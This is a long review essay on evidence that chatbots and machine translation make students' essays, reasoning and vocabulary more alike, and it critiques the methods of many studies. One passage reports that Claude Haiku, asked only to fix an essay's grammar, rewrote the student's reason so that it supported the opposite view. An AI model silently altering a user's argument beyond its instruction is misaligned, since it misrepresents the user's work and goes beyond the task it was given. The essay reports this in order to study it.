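Using several sources of ideas might preserve more variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* argues that one general assistant may pull many writers towards the same ideas, while several assistants with different roles may expose them to a wider range, at the risk of distracting them. The timing of the student's contribution may also matter. A student who chooses her angle before opening the chatbot has already fixed part of the essay, whereas one who only edits at the end may keep the chatbot's angle. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative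 Writing?* notes that earlier experiments on homogenisation rarely varied when people contributed or checked whether their contributions survived the AI's later changes.

Some students react to chatbots by trying harder to be different. Scholastic describes Ritika Vakharia, a high school senior in Georgia who asked ChatGPT for admissions essay ideas. She found them too broad and impersonal, even after she mentioned that she taught dance to younger students, so she came up with a more personal theme herself. She said she felt more pressure to find a unique topic because a chatbot could now produce a basic one. Every applicant who wants to stand out has the same incentive. But whole essays still became less distinct across the four universities, so any applicants who reacted as she did were too few, or changed too little, to prevent this.

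## Whether reasoning becomes more alike

Similar essays aren't enough to show that students have begun to think alike. Suppose every student in a class now writes an essay about banning cars that runs from a thesis through three linked reasons to an objection and a rebuttal. The structure would still have to reflect a way of reasoning, and that reasoning would have to be the students' own rather than the chatbot's. If the worry is about students' minds and not just their coursework, they would also have to keep reasoning that way after they stopped using the chatbot. There is good evidence that rewriting by a chatbot makes essays more similar in structure, but each further step has less support.

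### Whether assisted essays share a structure

The most detailed evidence on structure comes from Inoshita and colleagues. They used 1,375 student essays from a public collection, about half on the advantages of limiting car use and the rest on whether the American electoral college works. GPT-5-mini rewrote each essay three times. One request was simply to improve the essay, one was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs better, and one was to rewrite the essay in the model's own way. The model also wrote 1,375 essays from the assignment alone. Including the originals, this made 6,875 essays in five groups.

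GPT-5 then scored every essay on five features of its structure. The table shows how much the variance of the scores changed from the students' originals. This change is the homogenisation index with its sign reversed, so a negative figure means the essays became more alike.

| Feature | "Improve" | "Add counterarguments" | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections within and between paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
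| Departure from standard templates | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The narrowing in the first two rows held for both topics. Essays at the two extremes moved towards the same kind of organisation. The average score of the 34 essays that departed most from standard templates fell from 2.86 out of 5 to 2.05, while that of the 505 essays at the bottom of the scale rose from 1.00 to 1.72. A teacher would probably welcome the improvement in the 505 weaker essays but might never notice the decline in the other 34.

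The viewpoint score reflects how many viewpoints an essay contains and how well it brings them together. A larger variance therefore means that essays differed more in this respect, not that the whole set covered more viewpoints. When the request included counterarguments, the average score rose from 1.62 to 3.43. If GPT-5-mini gave most of the car-ban essays the same objection, such as one about ambulances, their scores would rise even as their content became more alike. The increase in variance also came almost entirely from the electoral college essays.

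Inoshita and colleagues put most weight on depth of argument, meaning the number of steps between evidence and claim. Because the same model narrowed or widened the range depending on the request, they conclude that homogenisation comes from how people use AI and isn't built into it. But the marking scale may explain much of this reversal. If a marker gives only whole marks and always chooses between two neighbouring ones, the average determines the variance. The students' essays averaged 2.13 for depth, so 13% would have a 3 and the rest a 2, and the variance would be 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.11. After the request to improve, the average was 3.04, so nearly every essay would have a 3, and the variance would be 0.04. After the request for counterarguments, the average was 3.36, which would give a variance of 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23.

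The actual variances followed much the same pattern, at about 0.07, 0.04 and 0.14. The range may therefore have widened mainly because the new average fell between two marks. Even if the increase is taken at face value, the standard deviation grew only from 0.27 to 0.37 on a five-point scale.

More importantly, no student in this study used a chatbot. The paper's title is about whether AI homogenises student thinking, but the students had finished their essays before GPT-5-mini received them. The experiment shows what a model does to a student's text when nobody intervenes. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a real exchange with a student could weaken or strengthen the convergence.

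### Whether structure reveals reasoning

An essay presents reasons in an order that suits the reader, which may not be the order in which the writer thought of them. A student may decide that car bans are unfair because her father drives a van, and only then look for three respectable reasons. Her essay would have had a tidy structure even in 2015, before students wrote with chatbots.

Of the five features, connections between paragraphs converged the most, but they may reveal the least about reasoning. A chatbot could make two essays' scores for connections converge by giving them the same smooth transitions and putting an objection in the same place, even if one essay generalised from a single city and the other argued from a principle.

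The kind of evidence writers offer is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 American adults to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and used GPT-4o to sort the arguments by type. People who had a chatbot write much of the text cited more statistics and expert opinion, and relied less on personal experience, than people who wrote without one. Their essays also contained about half as many pronouns.

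As with coursework style, the typical argument can change without the group becoming more uniform. The group's arguments would become more alike only if statistics largely replaced the personal stories, since a chatbot can offer everyone the same well-known findings about income and happiness.

### Whose reasoning an essay contains

When GPT-5-mini rewrote the students' essays, it supplied much of the structure. Inoshita and colleagues calculated an average profile for each group of essays across the five features. After the simple request to improve, the rewritten essays' profile was more than twice as far from the students' originals as from essays the model had written without a student's draft. The rewritten essays weren't just a blend of the two, so the students' drafts still made some difference. But if the model supplies most of the structure the essays share, their similarity is mainly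 evidence about the model.

Abdulhai and colleagues' user study is more informative about this, because real people decided how to use the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 45 participants to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o-mini available. Twenty-eight of the 55 were light users, who generated less than 40% of their text with it and mostly asked for information or advice. The other 27 were heavy users.

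The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as those who wrote alone. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster away from the rest, while the light users' essays were mixed in with those written alone.

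The researchers assigned chatbot access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have been neutral without it. Comparing all 55 participants who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral as often as people who wrote alone, the increase among all 55 would be about 34%, half the reported figure.

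More neutral essays don't always make a class more uniform either. If a fifth of students would have written neutral essays anyway, with the rest evenly split between for and against, a rise of this size would leave the three positions almost equally common. Some students would still lose something, because their essays wouldn't commit to their own opinions.

The study also weakens the case for inferring that students think alike because their essays are alike. The most similar essays came from the people who had written the least of them, and who recognised that the result didn't sound like them. A class that submits thirty nearly identical chatbot essays may therefore still have thirty different opinions about cars, which the teacher can't learn from the essays.

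### Whether polishing changes the argument

Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and model revisions of 86 university students' essays on self-driving cars. Even requests to correct only the grammar, which should be safer because the student has already made the argument, shifted the essays' embeddings noticeably and in a common direction, as did requests for minimal edits.

In one example, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to edit only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", removed "perhaps", and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently. The conclusion mostly survived, but the reason now supported the opposite view. A marker who looked only at the paragraph's flow might not notice.

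Abdulhai and colleagues report that models often changed students' conclusions in this way, though they support this mainly with examples. The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay. Some of these were about claims and evidence and could have encouraged changes beyond grammar, but the comments generally made the models' changes smaller.

The study of more than 880,000 texts seems to contradict this. Its press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says that language models are making writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. The main evidence for this is that most rewrites had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their originals.

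Both findings could be right, because they rest on different standards for what counts as a change. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Suppose two students' essays on the same question typically have a cosine of 0.90, or about 26 degrees. The angle between a rewrite at 0.95 and its original is then about 70% of the angle between two students' essays. The rewrite has clearly kept the subject, but it may have lost much of what made the essay different from the rest. Abdulhai and colleagues' map makes such shifts easier to see, because it plots only the two directions in which the essays differ most.

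The kind of text also matters. The larger study used rewrites of Reddit stories and scientific abstracts. A story about a quarrel with a landlord can keep its meaning even if every sentence changes, because the events stay the same. But a model that swaps "perks" and "cons" can reverse an argument while hardly changing its embedding.

The direction of the changes also matters across a whole class. If a human editor made some of thirty essays slightly more cautious and others slightly bolder, the class would stay about as varied as before. If a chatbot moves every essay slightly towards approval of self-driving cars, the class as a whole becomes more favourable, even though each student can honestly say that it kept her main point. Students who only want their grammar checked would therefore do well to reread the sentences that state their reasons.

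### What remains when the tool is gone

None of this shows that students reason differently on their own. To find that out, researchers have to test people again without the tool. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *When ChatGPT is gone*, with 61 university students over a week. On the first and last days, nobody used ChatGPT. On the five days in between, 31 students used it and 30 didn't. Each day, all the students listed creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and solved a practical problem, such as devising new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Thirty days later, they did one more object task without ChatGPT.

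While the students had ChatGPT, their ideas were more creative and more alike. Without it, the creative advantage largely disappeared, but the researchers emphasise that the similarity persisted. The table shows the average cosine similarity between ideas in the object task.

| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
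| Day 7, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, everyone alone | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap in similarity between the groups averaged 0.13 on the days with ChatGPT, 0.03 the day after and 0.06 a month later, so most of it had disappeared at both follow-ups. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", which is far too strong for differences of this size. The choice of object had a larger effect than any that remained from ChatGPT, since similarity among students who never used it ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the object.

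Results on a second measure in the same study were less consistent. Liu and colleagues reduced the embeddings to points on a flat map and measured the area that each group's ideas covered. They report that the ChatGPT group's narrower spread continued on day 7, but by their own figures for the object task, both groups covered the same area, 0.22. On day 30 the areas differed, at 0.15 for the former ChatGPT users and 0.23 for the others.

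The paper reports the day-30 result as highly significant, which may overstate the evidence. The similarity scores come from comparing ideas in pairs, and just 31 students make 465 pairs. One student with unusual ideas lowers the score of every pair she belongs to, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The paper doesn't explain whether its test allows for this. Day 30 also had only one task, about a sponge, and the groups might have differed less on another object.

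Kumar and colleagues' *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports two larger experiments, with 1,100 participants in total. Some participants received direct answers from a language model, some received coaching from one, and others had no help. Everyone then worked alone. The help could improve performance while people had it, but afterwards they tended to do no better than those who had no help, and sometimes did worse. The main finding therefore concerns loss of skill rather than whether people's reasoning became more alike.

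The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer tentatively supports a lasting effect. It separately analysed studies that gave people a new creative task after they had used AI, and found that their ideas remained somewhat more alike. The researchers call this a possible "rub-off" effect, according to Dolan, and warn that the evidence for it comes from relatively few studies. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is the kind of study this analysis would include, so the two results may not be independent.

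Listing uses for a sponge is also very different from building an argument. Someone who has seen ChatGPT suggest art projects for five different objects may suggest one for the sixth. ChatGPT has then influenced the person's answer, but this doesn't show that the person now weighs evidence differently.

Evidence about people's opinions is a little more relevant to how they argue. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media using a language model that researchers had slanted for or against it. Sourati and colleagues report that participants tended to adopt the model's position in their writing, and that their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. So a writer can adopt a view from a chatbot, and if many students used the same slanted model, their opinions could converge. But the researchers slanted the model deliberately, and a change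 of opinion soon after writing may not last.

### The MIT essay study

The best-known study of how chatbots affect people's thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three equal groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine, and one with no help. Each person wrote three essays on SAT questions, in separate sessions, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG).

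*A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (Chayka, 2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT users wrote essays that closely resembled one another. When asked whether fortunate people have a greater duty to help others, the ChatGPT users all argued that they do, while some people in the other groups criticised philanthropy. The ChatGPT users' essays were more alike in their conclusions as well as their style, but they were written while people were using the tool.

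The EEG recordings attracted more attention. The researchers measured how far activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together, and found the weakest coordination among ChatGPT users. These participants also found it harder to quote from the essays they had just written. Both results make sense if ChatGPT had done much of the writing, since composing less requires less coordination between brain areas and leaves less to remember.

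To look for a lasting effect, the researchers invited participants back for a fourth session. Only 18 returned. The nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone, and the other nine, who had written alone, now used it. Those who no longer had ChatGPT showed weaker coordination than people who had written alone throughout. The researchers took this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up when people leave mental work to a tool.

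Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, offered a simpler explanation. The people who had always written alone had already done so three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the experiment. A fair comparison would give both groups equal practice. In a formal comment on the study, Stankovic and colleagues criticised its small sample, EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of results.

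Abdulhai and colleagues cite the MIT study as demonstrating "neurological changes", but EEG records brain activity during a task, and a difference between groups doesn't establish that anyone's brain has changed. Weak coordination also doesn't mean that people think alike, since two students could both make little effort and still reach opposite conclusions. Even if a larger study confirmed every EEG result, researchers would still have to compare the arguments that former ChatGPT users make when they write alone.

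### Sourati and colleagues on step-by-step reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani suggest that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user or developer has a model write out intermediate steps before answering, might make people's reasoning more alike. The technique often makes answers more accurate, so developers have made it central to how models handle difficult problems. They worry that people who keep seeing this style will come to treat it as the correct way to reason, and will make less use of intuition, analogy and other approaches.

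Their article appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. Grimmett describes it as an opinion paper in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an announcement from the researchers' university. The article supports its argument with other people's studies, which cover some parts of the argument much better than others.

Good evidence shows that people reason in different ways. In one study the article cites, children from the Menominee, a Native American people, tended to group animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. Both ways are valid, and each brings out something the other misses.

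There is also evidence that models reason more uniformly than people. When many people guess a quantity, their errors differ and partly cancel out, so the average can be very accurate. When a study used models in place of people, the models gave nearly identical, idealised answers. Step-by-step reasoning can also be the wrong method. In another experiment, GPT-4o had to learn to classify vehicles that followed a simple rule, with a few exceptions. Asking it to reason step by step made it four times slower to learn the correct labels, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions.

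But both results are about models. The article also cites evidence that people often accept suggestions that seem good enough, produce more similar ideas with ChatGPT, and show weaker brain coordination while writing with it. None of these studies tested whether people who use chatbots start to reason step by step or give up other ways of reasoning. Sourati and colleagues state that idea most directly in an earlier version of the article, where they write that these strategies "risk becoming internalized by users". In the published version, they suggest more cautiously that widespread use of the technique may discourage abstract or intuitive reasoning, and they acknowledge that there are no long-term studies of how people's reasoning strategies change.

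The conjecture is plausible, since students learn ways of arguing from what they read. But teachers were telling students to show their working long before chatbots, so step-by-step reasoning may already be the norm in many classrooms. The format also leaves room for different arguments, since one student can reason from the cost of buses and another from a right to clean air.

Chatbots might introduce some students to unfamiliar ways of reasoning. A student who has only solved equations with algebra could ask a chatbot for a solution using a graph. Researchers could test whether students' reasoning becomes more alike or more varied by giving them problems with several good solutions, recording which method each student chooses, and repeating this after a year in which only some of them have used a chatbot. If the chatbot users increasingly chose the same method when working alone, that would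 be direct evidence that their reasoning had become more alike.

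## What translation tools do to the range of second-language writers

Because a translation tool supplies most of the wording, second-language writers can use it to say things they otherwise couldn't, but their wording may be somewhat less varied.

### Why rarer words drop out

A word often has several good translations. In Spanish, "picture" can be *imagen*, *foto* or *visión*, among others. If human translators chose *imagen* 60% of the time, *foto* 25% and *visión* 15%, a tool that always picked the likeliest word without using context would write *imagen* every time. In practice, tools do use context, so a mention of a camera makes *foto* more likely. But where the context leaves the choice open, the tool picks the most common option, and so uses it more often than the translators whose work it was trained on.

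In *Lost in Translation* (2019), Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way found this pattern in three kinds of translation system they trained on European Parliament debates. When translating into Spanish, all the systems used *imagen* more often than the human translators had, and the rarest alternatives to it disappeared.

The same mechanism affects grammar. The English sentence "I am intelligent" doesn't show the speaker's sex, but the French adjective does, so the tool has to pick a form, and it tends to pick the masculine. A woman who knows little French may hand in the wrong form without noticing.

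*Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021) counted the French forms of "president". Each system translated the sentences it had been trained on, which should be the easiest test. The table compares the original French with the output of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current tools.

| Form | Original French | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| *président* (masculine) | 93,774 | 92,946 |
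| *présidents* (masculine or mixed plural) | 2,029 | 1,952 |
| *présidente* (feminine) | 1,490 | 617 |
| *présidentes* (feminine plural) | 8 | 0 |

The masculine forms hardly changed, while the feminine singular fell by 59%.

For French, the type-token ratio of the system's output as a whole fell by 31%, but MTLD, which reflects how soon words start to repeat in running text, fell by only 3%. Any one page was therefore almost as varied as a page by a human translator, but many words that people use only occasionally no longer appeared anywhere in the collection.

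*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) warns that comparing individual texts can hide homogenisation. A model has learned from millions of writers, so one of its texts may contain a wider vocabulary than one person's text, even if a thousand of its texts are more alike than a thousand people's. Vanmassenhove also fears that future models, trained partly on machine-written pages, could permanently lose rare forms of language. This is a forecast in a position paper, and she accepts that new designs might prevent the loss.

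The early systems were also much smaller than commercial ones. Not every study found a loss of variety. *Thesis proposal* (2024), a review of this research, cites an analysis in which the systems in a 2019 news translation competition used as wide a variety of words as human translators. It adds that news is a poor test because it seldom calls for inventive vocabulary. It also cites a study of English-to-Slovenian translation that initially found more variety in the machine's version.

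### Chatbots, dedicated tools and human translators

Newer comparisons don't produce a consistent ranking either. In *Lexical Diversity and Syntactic Complexity in AI-Translated Legislative Texts*, which covers 20 Chinese texts, ChatGPT-4o and DeepL Pro both used a less varied vocabulary overall than human translators. But more variety isn't obviously better in a law, where readers expect each term to keep the same meaning.

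Yu (2024), in *Lexical diversity and syntactic complexity in ChatGPT translation*, found that ChatGPT's translations had higher lexical density than those by DeepL or human translators. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, such as nouns and verbs. It doesn't measure variety. "Prices rise, prices fall, prices rise" consists entirely of content words but uses only three different ones.

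Chatbots also differ from one another. In *GenAIese*, Zou, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 translate 11 academic texts (3,498 sentences) from English into Chinese. GPT-4o used a richer vocabulary, but DeepSeek-V3 scored higher for overall quality, so the best-rated translator doesn't necessarily give a student the most varied wording. Sentence structure may have improved more clearly than vocabulary. According to the literature review in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), machine translations have less varied structures than human ones, but large language models translate less literally than earlier systems.

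### What editing restores

Translators often post-edit, which means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared type-token ratios across six sets of translations. In every set, translations from scratch had the most varied vocabulary and raw machine output had the least. The raw output scored 2.9% to 10.9% below the translations from scratch, and the post-edited texts scored 1.2% to 4.8% below. Editors restored only some of the missing variety, probably because the draft had already suggested a word.

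Five of the six comparisons have a flaw. In two, volunteers translated from scratch while professionals edited the machine translations. In three others, the human translators worked from a Czech original, while the machine translated from a version in another language. The sixth, Chinese news translated into English, had neither problem, and its post-edited texts showed the largest shortfall, 4.8%.

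Students seem to leave a draft's vocabulary largely unchanged. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had GPT-5 translate 18 British newspaper editorials into French, once with a plain request and once with a request for varied words and natural French sentences. The second request raised the average type-token ratio by 6% and produced sentences that followed the English structure less closely.

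Twelve master's students in translation then edited one of the editorials, six starting from each version. The table shows the average type-token ratio in a moving 50-word window.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.847 | 0.852 |
| Request for variety | 0.864 | 0.867 |

The wording of the request made three to five times as much difference as the students' editing. In sentence structure, however, the students made the literal version freer and the free version more literal, until the two no longer differed significantly. Those who received the more idiomatic version also seemed to make fewer edits and miss more mistakes, perhaps because fluent French gave them less reason to look for any.

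Within each group, the students' vocabulary scores differed by only about 0.004 from a typical score. This is not clear evidence of homogenisation, because the students had all edited the same draft and nobody translated the editorial from scratch for comparison. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite an experiment in which students' post-edited texts had a less varied vocabulary than their translations from scratch, but they describe the wider evidence on post-editing as conflicting.

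*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compares people with one another, although they edited text that a chatbot had written, not translated. Their edited texts were much closer in style to other participants' edited texts than to their own unaided writing (effect size 1.14). Each text still resembled its editor's own style more than other people's. The edits made the texts more personal but left in place features common to all of them. A second-language writer may leave more of the text unchanged because she has less confidence in her ear for the language.

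A student can also translate a text herself and ask a model to check it. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human editors changed 52% of the segments in human drafts, while models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families changed 87% to 99%. The models were also more likely to rewrite free wording than literal wording. The tendency was weak (a correlation of about −0.10 in one model), but it means that a student who phrases something in her own way is slightly more likely to have it changed than one who translates word for word.

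### Tu's study of business translation

Tu (2024), in *Navigating the Convenience Trap with ChatGPT and Google Translate*, applied the worry about homogenisation to Vietnamese students learning to translate into English. The "convenience trap", the idea that easy tools lead learners to skip practice they need, appears only in the title, and the study does not test it.

Tu, who works at Van Lang University in Ho Chi Minh City, began with three passages from a business translation textbook and compared its recommended translations with those by ChatGPT and Google Translate. One sentence explains what reflects the economic link between the Mekong Delta and Ho Chi Minh City, and where most of the road traffic passes:

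| Version | What reflects the link | Where the goods pass |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "the demand for goods transportation between the two regions" | "pass through Mỹ Thuận" |
| Google Translate | "the need to transport goods back and forth" | "cross My Thuan" |
| Textbook | "the two-way commodity transport volume" | "always crosses My Thuan Bridge" |

The Vietnamese *nhu cầu* means need or demand, so both tools' translations are closer to the original than the textbook's "volume". Tu nevertheless admires the textbook's first phrase as an intuitive leap that the tools couldn't make. The textbook's better contribution is "Bridge", which tells a foreign reader what Mỹ Thuận is. The two tools also produced different nouns, so the example is poor evidence that they converge.

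The textbook has one advantage that Tu doesn't discuss. In another passage it prints alternatives side by side, such as "investment efficiency" and "rate of return on investment", which shows students that they have a choice. ChatGPT and Google Translate each returned a single version.

For the second part, Tu asked ChatGPT to write 30 new Vietnamese texts, 15 modelled on the sentence above and 15 on a sentence from an official project document. ChatGPT and Google Translate each translated all 30 into English. Each pair of translations was scored from 1 to 5 for how similar its nouns and noun phrases were.

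| | Economic trends | Project documents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 4.33 | 4.13 |
| Standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Pairs with high similarity (4–5) | 10 | 12 |
| Pairs with partial similarity (3–4) | 4 | 3 |
| Pairs with low similarity (1–3) | 1 | 0 |

Tu takes these scores as a sign that the tools are standardising language. The paper doesn't explain who gave the scores or whether anyone checked them. Whole-number scores with a mean of 4.13 can't have a standard deviation as low as 0.27, so the scorer must have used fractions, but the paper gives no rule for assigning them.

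Even perfectly accurate scores couldn't show that the tools reduce variety, because no group of human translators worked on the same sentences. Ten professionals might well have averaged 4.2 among themselves, since *lạm phát* is "inflation" whoever translates it and officials expect standard terms in project documents. The textbook can't serve as the human comparison because it gives only one recommended version of each passage and covers none of the 30 new texts.

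The source sentences also make agreement between the tools more likely. ChatGPT wrote each set of 15 by imitating a single example, and probably produced conventional phrases that have conventional translations. The tools might have differed more often on students' own Vietnamese, with its half-finished thoughts and local expressions.

No student translated or edited anything in the study, so it can't show what learners do with the output. It also can't support Tu's broader concern that less dominant languages such as Vietnamese are losing their richness, because all the translations are in English. Testing that concern for Vietnamese would require Vietnamese texts, such as machine translations from English or essays that students write in their first language after years of using the tools.

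Tu's result suggests that a student who checks ChatGPT's translation against Google's will often find the same nouns, at least in routine business prose. That agreement is weak confirmation at best, and she would do better to look elsewhere for alternatives.

### Richer vocabulary in each learner's text

In some studies of learners' own texts, a tool improved the vocabulary. Kwok, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a translation assistant?*, had GPT-3.5 edit 85 Chinese-to-English translations by translation undergraduates in Hong Kong. The edited versions had a richer vocabulary. The effect on grammar was inconsistent, with longer clauses and more elaborate noun phrases but fewer subordinate clauses.

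Kwok and colleagues calculated these measures separately for each text, so their results do not show whether the translations became more alike. Suppose four students describe a policy as "good", "nice", "helpful" and "useful", and the model changes all four words to "beneficial". Each text now contains a more advanced word, but the group uses one word instead of four. A tool could also make the group more varied if all four students had written "good", because it was the only suitable word they knew, and the tool gave them different replacements.

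Learners' spelling mistakes also complicate the comparison. A dozen spellings of "accommodate" can count as a dozen different words, so correcting them lowers the measured variety. Researchers would therefore need to correct the spelling in the unaided texts before comparing them with the assisted ones.

The Hong Kong students didn't take part in the editing. Neither they nor the student editors in Scourneau and De Faria Pires's study had to write later without a tool, so the results can't show whether learners keep any of the new words. A student might remember "beneficial" after seeing it in her own sentence, or she might never have read the edited version closely.

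Agarwal and colleagues compared writers with one another and found that suggestions from GPT-4o made Indian participants write more like Americans. But those participants were composing in English, whereas a translation tool starts from a finished text in the writer's own language. The translation may therefore keep the food or festival she chose to write about, even if it doesn't keep her phrasing.

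### Essays that ChatGPT writes in English

A second-language writer can also skip translation and ask a chatbot for an essay in English. In *More human than human?*, Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025) compared 30 argumentative essays by undergraduates at an Australian university, all non-native speakers of English, with 30 by ChatGPT-3.5 on the same topics. The students chose their own topics, which included fast fashion in Indonesia and parenting styles.

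"Health" was the most frequent word in both sets. The students' next most frequent words were "sleep", "students" and "children", while ChatGPT's were more abstract. Its essays used "challenges" 112 times and "impact" 107 times, although they were about a quarter shorter than the students'. Neither word is among the students' twenty most frequent, so the students used each at most 58 times. Such words fit almost any topic, and their frequency across 30 subjects suggests that a class of ChatGPT essays would share a general vocabulary even if every student had picked a different question.

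The study's other results are harder to use because some of them are inconsistent. The students wrote "emotional" 81 times and "intelligence" 90 times, and one of them wrote an essay on emotional intelligence in the workplace. Yet "emotional intelligence" is missing from a list that should include every pair of words they used more than five times. "Emotional" also occurs 81 times in ChatGPT's essays, but the keyword analysis implies that it was about 15 times as common there as in the students' essays.

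Zhang and Crosthwaite also contradict themselves about variety. They say in their abstract that the students used the more varied vocabulary, but in their discussion they say ChatGPT did. They didn't calculate a standard measure such as the type-token ratio, which might have shown which statement was right.

The study's design couldn't measure homogenisation. Most topics had one student essay and one ChatGPT essay, so the study can't show whether several ChatGPT essays on the same question would be more alike than several students' essays. Three of the topics concern the release of nuclear wastewater into the sea, and comparing those essays would have been a start. No student in the study used ChatGPT, so it also doesn't show what happens when a learner writes with the chatbot's help.

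*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with first- and second-language writers and found that the newer models were less human-like in the variety of their words. This doesn't mean that their vocabulary had shrunk, because a model can also differ from people by using a wider variety of words.

### Adult English classes

Beginners probably depend on translation tools more than the undergraduates in these studies, because they can write so little without them. In *AI translation tools are reshaping ESOL, but not for the better*, Baba-Ahmed (2026) describes marking a learner's response to "Write about your daily routine" in an entry-level class in English for speakers of other languages (ESOL). The precise grammar and flowing ideas didn't match what she knew of the learner's level. When she asked how the learner had produced the text,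 the learner said they had used a translation tool.

In her classes, learners also photograph reading texts to translate them, and record speech and convert it before trying to understand it. She doesn't want a ban, because the tools help beginners take part and feel less isolated, and many of her students work long hours and have families to look after. But she objects that learners who use the tools for everything never search for a word or make mistakes that a teacher could explain.

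This is one teacher's opinion piece about learning. Baba-Ahmed reports that the translated texts no longer showed what each learner could do, but doesn't say whether they resembled each other. The unaided versions might well have been more alike. A beginner with two hundred words of English has few ways to describe a day, so half the class may write that they wake up at seven and drink tea. With a translation tool, a night cleaner could describe what an empty office sounds like at four in the morning. Her teacher would learn more about her life from that text but would find it harder to judge her English.

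## The convenience trap: how ease of use could narrow a learner's range

The phrase "convenience trap" has no settled definition. Tu used it in the title of the Vietnamese translation study without setting out the argument, which has four steps:

1. A chatbot or translation tool saves a student effort.
2. That effort was the practice through which she would have built up a vocabulary and ideas of her own.
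3. Without them, she can't judge the tool's output or depart from it.
4. So she relies on the tool more, and practises even less.

The four steps are about one learner's skills. They lead to homogenisation if the tool also gives her classmates similar text.

Riley (2026) argues in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* that teenagers are willingly automating their thinking and learning less as a result. The Star's *What do students lose when they stop writing?* (2026) reports that educators worry many students can no longer write essays without AI. Some may never have learned to, since a student who started university at 18 in 2025 was about 15 when ChatGPT came out.

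### Whether the tools save effort

Inoshita and colleagues cite a study in which graduate students who had guidance on using AI cut their writing time by 56.7% while their work improved from A− to A. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter.

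However, students can put the time they save to good use. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but the share of time spent writing was 5 percentage points lower in the group with access to AI, and the share spent reading and searching was 4 points higher. These students had little reason to hurry, though, because they couldn't leave the session early, whereas a student at home who finishes an essay sooner can spend the saved time on something other than studying.

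### Whether that effort was useful practice

The best-known experiment to test students after taking a tool away was in mathematics, not writing. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the term's material in four 90-minute sessions.

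One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with textbooks alone. When students no longer had the tools, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than the textbook group's. The GPT Tutor group avoided most of this harm.

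This result may not carry over to essays. A student who copies "x = 7" learns nothing about algebra, whereas one who copies a paragraph on carbon capture may at least read it and pick up a fact or a word. But learning to write takes years, so the harm from skipped practice could build too slowly for a short experiment to detect.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction trials, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the answer to each problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

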